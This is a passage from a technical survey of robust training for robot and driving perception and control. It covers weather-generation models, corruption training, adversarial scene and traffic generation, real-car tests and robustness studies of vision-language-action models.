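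The choice can change which network looks better. Suppose network A misjudges a car's lateral position by 0.1 m in 99% of weather conditions and by 2 m in the other 1%, while network B misjudges it by 0.3 m in all of them.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.12 m | 0.3 m | A |
| Largest error | 2 m | 0.3 m | B |
| Largest error outside the worst 5% of conditions | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | A |
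| Average error within the worst 5% of conditions | 0.48 m | 0.3 m | B |

Which network is safer depends on how long a condition lasts. If the condition changes at random with every image, as sensor noise does, network A's rare 2 m error moves the car in the lane-keeping example about 0.5 m off centre before it recovers. If the condition is fog that lasts for the whole drive, the car settles 2 m off centre, which is outside its lane. Ignoring 1% of changes then means failing on one drive in a hundred, so a share ρ that is harmless for noise can be unacceptable for weather.

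### Domain randomization

Domain randomization minimizes the average loss over random scenes, which usually come from a simulator. For each training scene, the simulator samples new textures, colours, lights and camera positions, and sometimes new masses and friction. The scenes must vary enough that a real scene falls within the range the network has learned to handle, but they don't have to look realistic. The simulator also records where every object is, so the correct outputs are exact and need no manual labelling.

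Robotics researchers first used the method to avoid collecting real training images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a collision-avoidance policy in simulated corridors with random textures and lighting, then used it to fly a real quadrotor indoors. Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real images, and a robot arm using its estimates picked up the target object in 38 of 40 trials, some in heavy clutter. This success rate doesn't measure how often the arm knocked into other objects.

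Randomization also works for physics. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. The real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row with randomized training, compared with zero without it. These trials located the block with a motion-tracking system, so they provide little evidence about vision.

The designer has to choose the range of each simulated variation. A range that is too narrow misses real conditions, while one that is too wide makes the network learn to handle scenes that will never occur, which may use up capacity or make it overcautious. Random sampling also rarely produces a particular hard combination, such as a low sun on a wet road.

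### Learning a model of weather from images

No simple formula turns a photograph of a sunny street into one of the same street in snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas therefore learn the change from data. For snow on traffic signs, the method works as follows:

1. Collect one set of clear images and one set of snowy images. Neither set needs labels, and the two don't have to show the same signs.
2. Train a generator to translate clear images into snowy ones. The paper uses MUNIT, an existing translation network that encodes an image as content (the sign) and a separate nuisance code (the weather). Decoding the same content with different nuisance codes gives versions with different amounts of snow.
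3. Freeze the generator. For each labelled clear image, use random draws or a search to choose one or more values of the nuisance code δ.
4. Train the classifier on the generated images with the original labels, and also on the original images with weight λ.

The last step has three variants. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random codes per image and trains on all k results, so it targets the average loss. Model-based robust training (MRT) also draws k random codes but keeps only the result with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes k gradient steps through the generator to increase the loss, similar to PGD but in the space of weather codes.

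MRT is closer to random sampling than its description suggests. In the published pseudocode, each draw assigns a code to every image in a batch, and the algorithm keeps the draw with the highest total loss over the batch, so hard and easy codes mostly cancel out. If losses vary independently with standard deviation s, the hardest of ten draws is on average about 1.5s above the mean for a single image, but raises the average loss of a 64-image batch by only about 0.2s. This would explain why MRT and MDA nearly always perform about equally well.

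### Results and dependence on the generator

The most relevant test for robots uses traffic signs at increasing levels of simulated bad weather. The generator learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier trained with MRT on labelled images at level 0 only. The two comparison methods had an advantage because they also received labelled images at level 2. The table gives accuracy at level 5, the most severe.

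| Change | Standard training | Adversarial training (PGD) | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT was best in every row, and its lead was usually larger at level 5 than at level 3. Pixel-level adversarial training helped in haze but made results worse in rain and when colours faded.

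A generator that had learned changes in brightness from German traffic signs could be reused on a different set of signs, where it raised accuracy from 47.6% to 73.0%. Two generators can also be chained to handle combined changes. On ImageNet photographs with both low contrast and fog, MDA with a chained generator reached 23.2% accuracy, compared with 8.4% for standard training. An accuracy of 23.2% is still too low for a robot to use.

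Another ImageNet comparison is less trustworthy because something probably went wrong with its AugMix baseline on snow, contrast and brightness. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, scored only about 1% on these corruptions, while random guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%. MDA beat it on them by 30 to 52 percentage points. In fog, where AugMix worked normally, it scored 29.1% and MDA scored 24.6%.

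Searching harder for bad weather didn't reliably improve accuracy. On photographs of house numbers with changed brightness, MAT's accuracy fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.6% with five. In most experiments, random sampling did at least as well as gradient search, the opposite of what researchers find for pixel attacks. This may be because a weather code has so few dimensions that random draws cover it well, while gradient search may keep finding the same extreme codes. However, MAT was clearly best for brightness changes on German traffic signs, at 64.8% against 50.4% for MRT.

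All three variants depend on the quality of the generator. Robey, Hassani and Pappas saved copies of one generator at points between 10 and 4,000 training steps and trained a classifier with each copy. The earliest copy produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it was no better than one with standard training. Accuracy on the shifted images rose as the generator improved.

Generated images must also keep their labels correct, however realistic they look. The generator's objective requires its images, taken together, to have the same distribution as real snowy ones, and a generator that swapped two equally common signs while adding snow would still meet it perfectly. MUNIT's separation of content from weather discourages such swaps but doesn't rule them out. Steering needs more precision than sign recognition. If a generator moved the road edge by 20 cm whenever it added snow, every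 image could look convincing and the network would still learn to drive 20 cm off course.

Proofs of robustness have the same limitation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes work towards certifying classifiers against real-world distribution shifts, with results on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. A proof that uses a learned generator to describe the shift covers the weather that the generator can produce, but it can't show that real snow is within that range.

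### Corruption training for steering networks

Steering networks can also train on simple image corruptions, which need no generator. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, start with nine corruptions: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They expect more complicated changes to behave roughly like combinations of the nine. Frost, for example, whitens and blurs an image.

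To choose the strengths, they measure how much each corruption changes the dataset using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images. This puts blur and brightness on a common scale. They then space the strengths closely where steering accuracy changes quickly with FID, and further apart where it changes slowly. The steering network was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

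In each training round, Shen and colleagues test the network at every level of every corruption and, for each corruption, pick the level that gives the lowest accuracy. They train on these nine altered datasets together with the original images. They finish by training on the original images alone, and stop if overall accuracy starts to fall. This is worst-case training over a short list of levels, and they choose one level per corruption for the whole dataset instead of searching separately for each image.

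AutoJoin, the method of Villarreal and colleagues, uses almost the same corruptions but chooses their strength at random. Training starts with clean images, and the maximum strength rises by a tenth of the full range after each epoch in which the loss improves. A decoder, used only during training, also learns to reconstruct the clean image. The table gives each method's average steering error, in degrees, on one driving dataset. All methods use the same small convolutional network.

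| Training | Clean images | One trained corruption | Several combined | Corruptions left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.35 | 11.33 | 25.03 | 10.94 |
| AugMix | 3.21 | 5.21 | 17.24 | 7.10 |
| MaxUp (hardest of several random versions) | 4.40 | 5.01 | 12.21 | 6.71 |
| Shen and colleagues | 3.08 | 3.76 | 16.27 | 6.01 |
| AutoJoin | 2.86 | 3.53 | 11.21 | 5.12 |

Both steering methods greatly reduced error on corrupted images and slightly reduced it on clean ones, which adversarial training usually increases. AutoJoin did better than Shen and colleagues' method and took up to 83% less time per epoch. But it also differs in its range of corruption strengths, gradual schedule and decoder, so the comparison doesn't show that random corruptions are better than worst-case ones.

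All these figures are steering errors on recorded images, and neither study drove a car.

### A real car in rain, mud and glare

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used a small neural network to steer a Volkswagen Passat from camera images. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450 m public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking the lane. They had trained the network on 292,000 images from this street. For a second version, they added one corrupted copy of each image, choosing at random from about 40 corruptions and several strengths, and continued training on the original and corrupted images together. The network design stayed the same, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the training.

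Both versions then drove the full route three times in each of five real conditions.

| Condition | Runs finished with corruption training | Runs finished without it | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | none |
| Wet road | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | left the road, collision |
| Mud on the windscreen | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | two oversteered, one collision |
| Sun glare | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | three collisions |
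| Raindrops | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | one collision, two oversteered |

This is the best evidence so far that robust training can make a moving robot safer. The failures happened physically, on a full-size car, and the disturbances were real, although the training corruptions only crudely imitated them. In normal conditions, the retrained network also strayed about 14% less from the reference path and steered more smoothly. By contrast, the adversarially trained networks in VISTA, some of them similarly small, crashed more often than standard ones even without an attack.

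If the runs were independent, chance alone would almost never produce a difference as large as 12 of 12 against 1 of 12 in the adverse conditions. The remaining failure rate is much less certain, since 12 successful runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 22%. Both versions were also tested on the street where they were trained, although in a different season. The corruption-trained version also had extra training, and no control version had the same amount of extra training on clean images. Such training probably would not have prevented the failures in mud and glare, but it might also have made driving smoother in normal conditions.

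The study also gives a reason to be careful with the steering errors in the previous table. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied simulated corruptions to the live camera feed of the original network and compared its driving with its errors on recorded images. The rank correlation between recorded error and failure rate was 0.56, but none of the five combinations of corruption and strength with the largest recorded errors was among the five worst on the road. Simulated raindrops, for example, caused fairly large errors on recordings, but the car still finished with them at full strength. Glass-like blur caused much smaller errors but made the car oversteer at three of the strengths. This compares corruptions for one network, not training methods, so a training method that halves recorded error may still improve driving, but it isn't safe to assume so.

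The same car also drove with a separate LiDAR (laser scanner) system that found obstacles by grouping nearby points and had no corruption training. For this system, accuracy on recorded data was an even poorer predictor of driving safety. Under random impulse noise, the system kept about 95% or more of its detections on recorded data, but the car failed at all three noise strengths. In some live runs, the system briefly stopped detecting parked cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that such gaps can cause a collision, so a LiDAR network trained on corruptions may need consistent detections over time as well as high average accuracy.

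### Damaged cameras and LiDAR in simulation

A car with a camera and LiDAR can also rely on whichever sensor still works. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving network to do this. During training, a program applies one of eight corruptions to the camera image, such as mud, glare or darkness, and one of five to the LiDAR scan. It also records how badly each part of the input is damaged. The network learns to estimate this damage, gives less weight to damaged regions, and shifts weight between the two sensors.

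They tested it in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, with a fault present throughout. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions, red lights and other infractions. TransFuser is an established network that combines the sensors' data without estimating damage.

| Fault | Driving score, TransFuser | Driving score, Tao and colleagues | Infraction multiplier (1 = none), TransFuser → Tao and colleagues |
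|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 | 0.40 → 0.51 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 | 0.34 → 0.47 |

The new network scored higher in all three cases and committed fewer or less serious infractions. With three repetitions and standard deviations of 5 to 7 points, each difference is only about two to two and a half standard errors, but all three are in the same direction. The scores are still low, and there are no fault-free scores to compare them with.

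Tao and colleagues state that the comparison networks had the same training data, but not whether those networks also trained on the damaged versions. If they didn't, some or all of the gain could come from training on faults alone.

An additional test with the damage-based weights switched off doesn't resolve this. With both sensors about half damaged, the error in the planned path peaked near 1.3 m without the weights and stayed near 0.3 m with them. But the network had trained with the weights on, so switching them off also gave its later layers inputs unlike those they had learned from. The test therefore probably overstates how much the design matters, and it measured path error instead of driving. A fair comparison would train both designs with and without faults and test how all four networks drive. Until then, the real-car study is better evidence for corruption training, since this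 study supports the combination of the weighted design and training with faults.

### Corruptions left out of training

No list of corruptions is complete, so training has to help with conditions that aren't on the list. It seems to help fairly well with stronger versions of a trained corruption. The traffic-sign classifiers handled snow at level 5 after training on generated snow at level 2. Training on crude simulations of raindrops and glare also prepared the Passat for the real ones. The retrained network finished all three runs on a wet road, which is a better example of a new condition because none of the corruptions imitates its reflections.

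Results are mixed on kinds of corruption that were not used in training. Shen and colleagues left seven out of training, including fog, snow, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression. In the steering table above, AutoJoin reduced the error by 69% on the corruptions it had trained on and by 53% on those seven. On a second driving dataset, it reduced the error by 67% on trained corruptions and 69% on the seven. But some of the seven closely resemble trained corruptions, since motion blur is a type of blur and fog is partly a loss of contrast.

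Rusak and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch, with a tuned noise level, improved classifiers even on corruptions unrelated to noise. Earlier studies had found no such transfer, possibly because they used much stronger noise. Rusak and colleagues then trained a small generator to find the most harmful noise distribution, rather than the most harmful change to each image, and this improved robustness further. Letting the noise in neighbouring pixels vary together raised accuracy in snow, because the noise then looked more like snowflakes.

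Training against attacks may improve robustness to natural corruptions more in larger driving systems than in image classifiers. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a network trained against attacks on its separate modules also planned more accurately under six natural corruptions, including snow and changed contrast. Path error averaged over the six fell by 0.15, but the error on an individual corruption could still have risen, as it did on fog for the adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

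Transfer is least likely for changes that don't resemble any used in training. None of the nine corruptions of Shen and colleagues moves the camera to the edge of the lane or puts an unfamiliar object on the road. A network can become very robust to rain and still be unable to recover from its own steering errors.

### When the weather changes the correct action

All of these image-based methods keep the original label, so an image altered to show rain is still paired with what the driver did on a dry day. This is reasonable for recognizing a sign, and mostly reasonable for steering at low speed, but it can be dangerous for a network that also controls speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², and about 24 m at 4 m/s² on a slippery road, before counting reaction time. If the network learns to output the same speed in both cases, its robustness to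 rain keeps it from slowing down when it should.

The Passat drove at a fixed 20 km/h, so its test couldn't reveal this problem. Tao and colleagues keep the target path the same when they corrupt the inputs, but their network also outputs an uncertainty estimate that a separate controller could use to slow the car. Randomizing friction as well as appearance in a simulator would avoid the problem if an expert or a reward supplied the correct action for each road surface. Engineers who only alter recorded images would have to correct the speed labels themselves or leave speed to a controller that measures grip and visibility directly.

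## Training on scenes chosen for their effect on control

Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a doorway with 10 cm to spare on each side. If its perception network places a distant wall 2 m too far away, the squared error is 4 m², but the robot doesn't change course. If the network places the doorway 12 cm too far to the left, the squared error is 0.0144 m², almost 280 times smaller, and the robot hits the frame. A search for images that raise the perception loss would favour the harmless error. Random fog or blur could cause either error, regardless of the error's effect on the robot.

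Several methods therefore search for scenes that raise a control cost, which measures how badly the robot moves, and then train on those scenes.

### Tracing control cost back to the scene

*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) applies this idea to robots that follow waypoints, which are positions to reach in order. A renderer turns a list of scene parameters v into an image, a perception and planning network turns the image into waypoints, and a controller plans a path through them. In the experiments, the renderer is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them.

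The controller uses model-predictive control, which means that it plans the next several actions by solving an optimization problem. If wₜ is the waypoint for step t, ζₜ the robot's planned state and uₜ its action, the control cost is

J(w) = min over u of Σₜ (wₜ − ζₜ)ᵀQ(wₜ − ζₜ) + Σₜ uₜᵀRuₜ

subject to the robot's dynamics and limits. Q sets the penalty for missing waypoints and R the penalty for effort. Software can differentiate the solution of this problem with respect to the waypoints. The chain rule then gives the gradient of J with respect to the scene parameters, through the network and the renderer.

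A one-step version shows which perception errors matter most. Suppose a robot shifts sideways by u metres to minimise J = (w − u)² + u², where w is the shift its perception calls for. The best action is u = w/2, which gives J = w²/2. If the robot is going straight (w = 0), an error that adds 0.1 m to w raises J by 0.005. If a box in its path already calls for a 2 m shift (w = 2), the same error raises J by 0.205, which is 41 times as much.

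The example also shows a weakness in J, which measures distance from the waypoints the network predicted, not from the correct ones. If the network misses the box and outputs w = 0, the cost falls from 2 to 0 and the robot drives into the box. In the navigation task, Agarwal and Chinchali add constraints to keep the planned path out of obstacles.

The method generates each new training example as follows:

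1. Take a training image and its scene parameters v.
2. Multiply v by a trainable matrix to get changed parameters v̄, and render the new image.
3. Run the network and the controller on this image to get J.
4. Change the matrix in the direction that lowers −J + κ‖v − v̄‖². The first term rewards a high control cost, and the second keeps the scene close to a real one.
5. Repeat the rendering, testing and updating 5 to 15 times, and keep the image with the highest J.

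After generating thousands of images, they retrain the perception and planning network on both the original and new images, leaving the controller unchanged. The last step chooses images by J alone, so the penalty κ guides the search but doesn't rule out an implausible image with a high J.

### Navigation, reaching and taxiing results

In the navigation task, a simulated robot crosses a flat map with elliptical obstacles. Agarwal and Chinchali compared their method with training on the original data, on additional similar data, and on images with random contrast, brightness and blur. The table gives the number of collisions in 2,200 test scenes.

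| Training | Scenes like the training data | Larger, closer obstacles | Generated adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| More similar data | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| Random image changes | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| Scenes chosen by control cost | 334 | 422 | 623 |

With larger obstacles, the method had 14% fewer collisions than random image changes and 28% fewer than the original training. (The paper gives 15.8% and 38.6% because it divides by the smaller count.) Average control cost in the same scenes was 33.6% lower than with random image changes. The robot still collided in 19% of these scenes.

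In the second task, a simulated arm reached for a ball among boxes. When the boxes were larger than in training, choosing scenes for their effect on control gave an average control cost 29.1% lower than random image changes did. A fourth baseline, CURL, learns features by matching differently altered copies of the same image. It did well on familiar scenes but no better than random image changes on unfamiliar ones.

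The reported gain of "up to 36.2%" comes from the third task, in which an aircraft must follow a runway's centre line. The network trained on afternoon images from the X-Plane flight simulator and was tested on night images. The gain is the reduction in average control cost on the night images compared with random image changes. The test calculated this cost for held-out images without letting the aircraft taxi, so it doesn't measure crashes or runway departures. The error in the predicted waypoints also fell, by 89.2%, so the lower control cost probably reflects better estimates and not just easier waypoints.

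However, the renderer had trained on night images, which the baseline's random changes could not use. According to the paper's appendix, those changes also included crops and rotations, which can move the centre line in the image and would have weakened the baseline if the labels stayed the same. A fairer comparison would train on random scenes from the same renderer. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from searching for a high control cost and how much from access to night scenes. This matters because random draws often did as well as gradient search when Robey and colleagues generated weather images.

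### DRAGEN

Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, use a similar search to train a whole policy by reinforcement learning. Their method, DRAGEN, is based on distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the expected cost under the worst distribution near the training distribution:

min over θ of max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E[C(π)]

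Here C(π) is the cost of running policy π, with weights θ, in an environment drawn from P, and P₀ is the distribution of training environments. An environment can be an object to grasp or the background in a camera's view. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the environments must move to turn one distribution into the other. Widening all 100 mugs in a set by 1 mm uses as much of the limit ρ as widening ten of them by 10 mm. The worst distribution can therefore differ from P₀ by large changes to a few environments, whereas an attack budget limits the change to each image separately.

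Distances between raw images are a poor measure of how environments differ for a robot's task. Ren and Majumdar therefore train an autoencoder that represents each environment as a point z in a latent space of 16 or 128 dimensions. They also train a small network that predicts the policy's cost C̃(z) from z. A penalty keeps this network's Lipschitz constant γ near 0.04, so the predicted cost changes by at most about 0.04 per unit of distance. Environments with very different predicted costs must then lie far apart. Another penalty keeps the latent coordinates small, because otherwise training could meet the Lipschitz target by stretching the space.

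Searching over all distributions within ρ is intractable. A Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a price λ for each unit of distance, which allows a separate search from each environment z₀:

min over θ of the average over z₀ of max over z of [C̃(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖]

If λ is at least γ, moving an environment never helps, because the penalty for moving it is at least as large as any possible rise in predicted cost. If λ is lower, gradient ascent can find harder environments. Within a ball of radius ρ, the average predicted cost can rise by at most γρ, but this bound doesn't apply to the true cost. In practice, the search stops once the predicted cost has risen by a set share of its range, such as 20%, so the algorithm never enforces a particular ρ.

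The full procedure repeats the following cycle 30 times:

1. Run the current policy in every training environment and record the true cost.
2. Retrain the autoencoder and cost predictor on these results.
3. Move 64 or 128 sampled environments towards higher predicted cost, decode them and add them to the training set.
4. Retrain the policy on the enlarged set.

### Pendulum and grasping results

Ren and Majumdar first tested DRAGEN on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright using images from a camera mounted on it. When a background landmark was closer to the pivot than in training, DRAGEN raised normalized reward to 0.43, from 0.36 without added images. It also raised reward when the landmark was farther away, smaller or larger. On the original backgrounds, reward fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.86.

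In tests with handwritten digits as backgrounds, the results depended on the details of the search. Without the Lipschitz penalty, the policy did worse on three of the seven digits than a policy trained without added images. The amount of extra difficulty also mattered. For one digit, reward was 0.73 without added images, 0.84 when the search raised the predicted cost by 20% of its range, and 0.51 when the increase was 50% of the range.

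For grasping, the policy trained on 255 synthetic objects. In one of the simulated tests with new objects, it scored 0.88 with DRAGEN, 0.81 with domain randomization (here, objects built from random shapes) and 0.75 with no added objects. On a physical arm, three policies from each method tried to pick up the same 40 household objects. The DRAGEN policies failed on 4 of 120 attempts, the domain-randomized policies on 12 and the policies without added objects on 19. The difference between 4 and 12 failures would be borderline evidence that DRAGEN works better than domain randomization even if the attempts were independent, and it is weaker because the same objects were used repeatedly. The study didn't measure contact forces or count objects knocked over.

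### Retraining and requirements

The two methods suit different robots because they obtain the cost gradient and the correct actions in different ways.

| | Agarwal and Chinchali | DRAGEN |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained part | perception and waypoint planning | the whole policy |
| Source of the gradient | derivatives of the renderer, network and controller | a learned cost predictor |
| Source of correct behaviour | waypoint labels | rewards from trial and error |
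| Rounds of generation | 1 | 30 |
| Main requirement | every component is differentiable | a simulator can run every generated environment |

Agarwal and Chinchali's approach suits robots with an established controller that engineers want to keep. DRAGEN also works when the simulator has no usable derivatives, as is common when objects touch, but its search is only as good as its cost predictor.

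### When the correct action changes

A generated obstacle in the robot's path makes the old waypoints wrong, so Agarwal and Chinchali relabelled the navigation and arm scenes using a conventional planner that knows every obstacle's position. They kept the old labels for the aircraft, assuming that the changes affected only weather and background, but the search doesn't ensure this. A centre line that appears farther away needs more steering and raises J even with perfect perception, so the gradient can favour moving the line, which makes the old label wrong. DRAGEN avoids wrong labels because the policy learns from the results of its actions, but it can still generate environments too hard to learn from.

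A high cost also doesn't show that the network made a mistake. Suppose the robot's path has a cost of 11 in one scene, where the best possible path has a cost of 10, and a cost of 8 in another, where the best possible is 2. A search for the highest cost picks the first scene, where the robot has little to learn. A search for the largest difference between the robot's cost and the best possible cost would pick the second. Neither method does this, although Agarwal and Chinchali already had a planner that could estimate the best path in two of their tasks.

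The search can also miss any harm that the cost leaves out. If the cost records only whether an arm lifts its target, a scene in which the arm sweeps a glass off the table counts as a success. Even when the cost includes a rare failure, a smooth predictor may hide it. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.04, DRAGEN's predicted cost can rise from 0 to 1 only over at least 25 units of latent distance, so it can't represent a sudden failure, such as when an object becomes slightly too wide for the gripper. The search also produced little useful variety when Ren and Majumdar used success or failure as the grasping cost, so they switched to a graded cost based on the lowest friction at which the grasp worked.

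### Adversarial traffic aimed at one planner

The closest recent successor for driving is *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, in which Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generate traffic that makes a particular end-to-end planner crash. Differentiating through a realistic video renderer would take too much compute, since rendering one 5.4-second scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours and an attack needs about 60 renders. They instead copy the planner's final planning layers and add a small network that feeds those layers vehicle and lane positions in place of images. They use the gradient through this copy to find how another vehicle should steer and accelerate to hit the car.

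A geometric solver then looks for an escape path, which becomes the training label. It rejected 15% of the attacks because no path cleared the other vehicle by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. Seyam and colleagues rendered 50 of the remaining scenes for each planner and retrained its planning layers on a mix of these scenes and normal driving.

They tested the planners in closed loop using NeuroNCAP, which re-renders recorded streets with another vehicle on a collision course. Each kind of added data in the table consists of 50 scenes, and the results for retrained planners are averages over three training runs.

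| Added training scenes | Collision rate, SparseDrive | Collision rate, DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted threats | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses with the original driving path as label | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The comparisons use the same renderer and number of scenes, so they are good evidence that such training can reduce collisions in closed loop. Collision rates in ordinary open-loop tests hardly changed. For DiffusionDrive, about 3.5 points of the 15-point advantage over scripted threats came from better labels, since training on the scripted scenes with the solver's escape paths as labels lowered its collision rate to 30.8%. Targeting the right planner made a large difference for DiffusionDrive but a smaller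 one for SparseDrive.

The results also suggest that better perception alone would have a limited effect. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and Seyam and colleagues left the perception layers unchanged. A vehicle counted as detected if the network picked it up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m, so the network could still have misjudged its speed or position. Detection mattered in frontal scenarios, where the car crashed in 56% of runs in which the threat was detected and 79% of runs in which it was not.

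The attacks cover only some of each planner's weaknesses. On recorded driving, the copies predicted just over half of the real planners' collisions, and each scene contains one attacker and no pedestrians. The escape solver is also given the attacker's whole future path, which a car on the road wouldn't have. Seyam and colleagues didn't attack the planner again after retraining it, but more rounds may be necessary, as they were for the four-legged robot described earlier. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a repeated version in which each round attacks the latest policy.

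### Solvable scenes and the right mixture

Training in adversarial traffic can also make a policy drive worse if the car has no way to avoid the crash. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains that every action in such a scene receives about the same large penalty, so the policy becomes overcautious or training collapses. Their method uses only scenes that at least one policy could get through safely, and chooses them according to the current policy's predicted ability. This reduced collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic, although their policy receives vehicle positions rather than camera images.

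In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the same requirement when searching for adversarial scenes for camera-based planners. This cut the share of conflicts for which they found no safe response from 15.0% to 1.0%. They also varied the share of adversarial scenes in the training data. Open-loop collisions on adversarial scenes were lowest when every available adversarial scene replaced its original, but closed-loop driving scores were highest at 25% or 50%. For UniAD, another end-to-end planner, the closed-loop score rose from 0.331 to 0.413 at 25%. More adversarial data is therefore not always better, though the best share is uncertain because the closed-loop test had only ten scenarios.

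The planner's design affects the result too. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) inserted vehicles on a collision course into recorded scenes and paired each with an avoidance path. Training on 100 such scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%, but cut UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD hit fewer stationary vehicles but slightly more oncoming and crossing ones. Its path error on new adversarial scenes had fallen from 16.8 m to 2.0 m in an open-loop test, so it had learned to match the avoidance paths without learning to avoid most collisions.

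SparseDrive received additional candidate paths for evasive manoeuvres, which may explain its larger gain, but without retraining those paths raised its collision rate to 57.0%. Its path error in normal driving also rose, from 0.95 m to 1.62 m at three seconds. Theocharous and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the best closed-loop performance, apparently on the same benchmark, so the 28.2% is probably optimistic. The figures can't be compared directly with those of Seyam and colleagues, whose unmodified SparseDrive started at 28.0% on the same benchmark.

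### Difficult objects and rooms

For robot arms, the adversary can change an object's shape. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly deform an object in simulation, test the policy on it and keep the shapes that cause the most failures. This search needs no gradients. They then retrain the policy on one of these shapes together with the original.

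A physical arm tried to insert two deformed, 3D-printed USB plugs, with 40 trials for each. Its success rate was 90% with the normal plug but 22.5% and 55% with the deformed ones. After separate retraining for each shape, those rates rose to 90% and 82.5%. The gains are large, but each policy was tested on the shape it had trained on, so they don't show that the arm can handle new shapes. The policies also received the plug's state directly rather than through a camera. In simulation, retraining on one of the shapes lowered success with the normal plug from 96% to 87.5%.

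People can also make scenes difficult by disturbing them while an operator demonstrates a task, as in *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025). These demonstrations include failed grasps and second attempts, which ordinary demonstrations lack. The arm trained on them also tried again after failing to grasp an object.

Newer methods try to choose problems that the robot can learn to solve. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a program that proposes scenes earns a positive score only if the robot's success rate on them later improves. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) builds navigation environments around a policy's weaknesses and keeps those that the policy solves in two or three of five trials. An environment that the robot solves half the time passes this filter 62.5% of the time, and an impossible one never passes. But an environment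 where the robot fails once in 100 runs passes only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the filter almost always discards environments where failures are rare, even if those failures would be dangerous.

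## Robust training of vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mostly from recorded demonstrations, so robust training usually alters those recordings. Four recent methods all raised task success under altered images, instructions or actions, and the studies that also measured success without alterations mostly found little or no loss. By contrast, the small steering networks in VISTA drove worse after adversarial training. None of the four VLA studies counted collisions, so they don't show whether the robot arms do less damage.

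### How a VLA produces actions

Engineers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a network pretrained on images and text and fine-tuning it on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA divides the range of each action value into bins and predicts a bin for each value in turn, much as a language model predicts words. π0, another widely used VLA, outputs continuous values through flow matching, which turns random noise into an action.

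To train π0, a program mixes a demonstrated action A with random noise ε, in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives this mixture, the images and the instruction (together called o), and predicts the velocity v that leads from the noise to the action. The correct velocity is A − ε, so the loss is

‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

For example, if A = 0.4, ε = −0.6 and τ = 0.5, the mixture is −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1. Moving at that velocity for the remaining half of the way leads to 0.4, the demonstrated action. When the robot is deployed, it has no demonstrated action, so the network starts from fresh noise and follows the velocities it predicts in small steps.

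### Changes that break current models

Most robustness tests of VLAs use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which good models succeed in about 95% of runs. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions lowered success much less, apparently because the models largely ignored the instructions.

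*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) tested π0 under 17 changes. The model succeeded in 96.0% of unaltered runs and in 93% to 94% of runs with different lighting, blur or irrelevant objects on the table. Setting a tenth of the pixels to extreme values reduced success to 20.8%.

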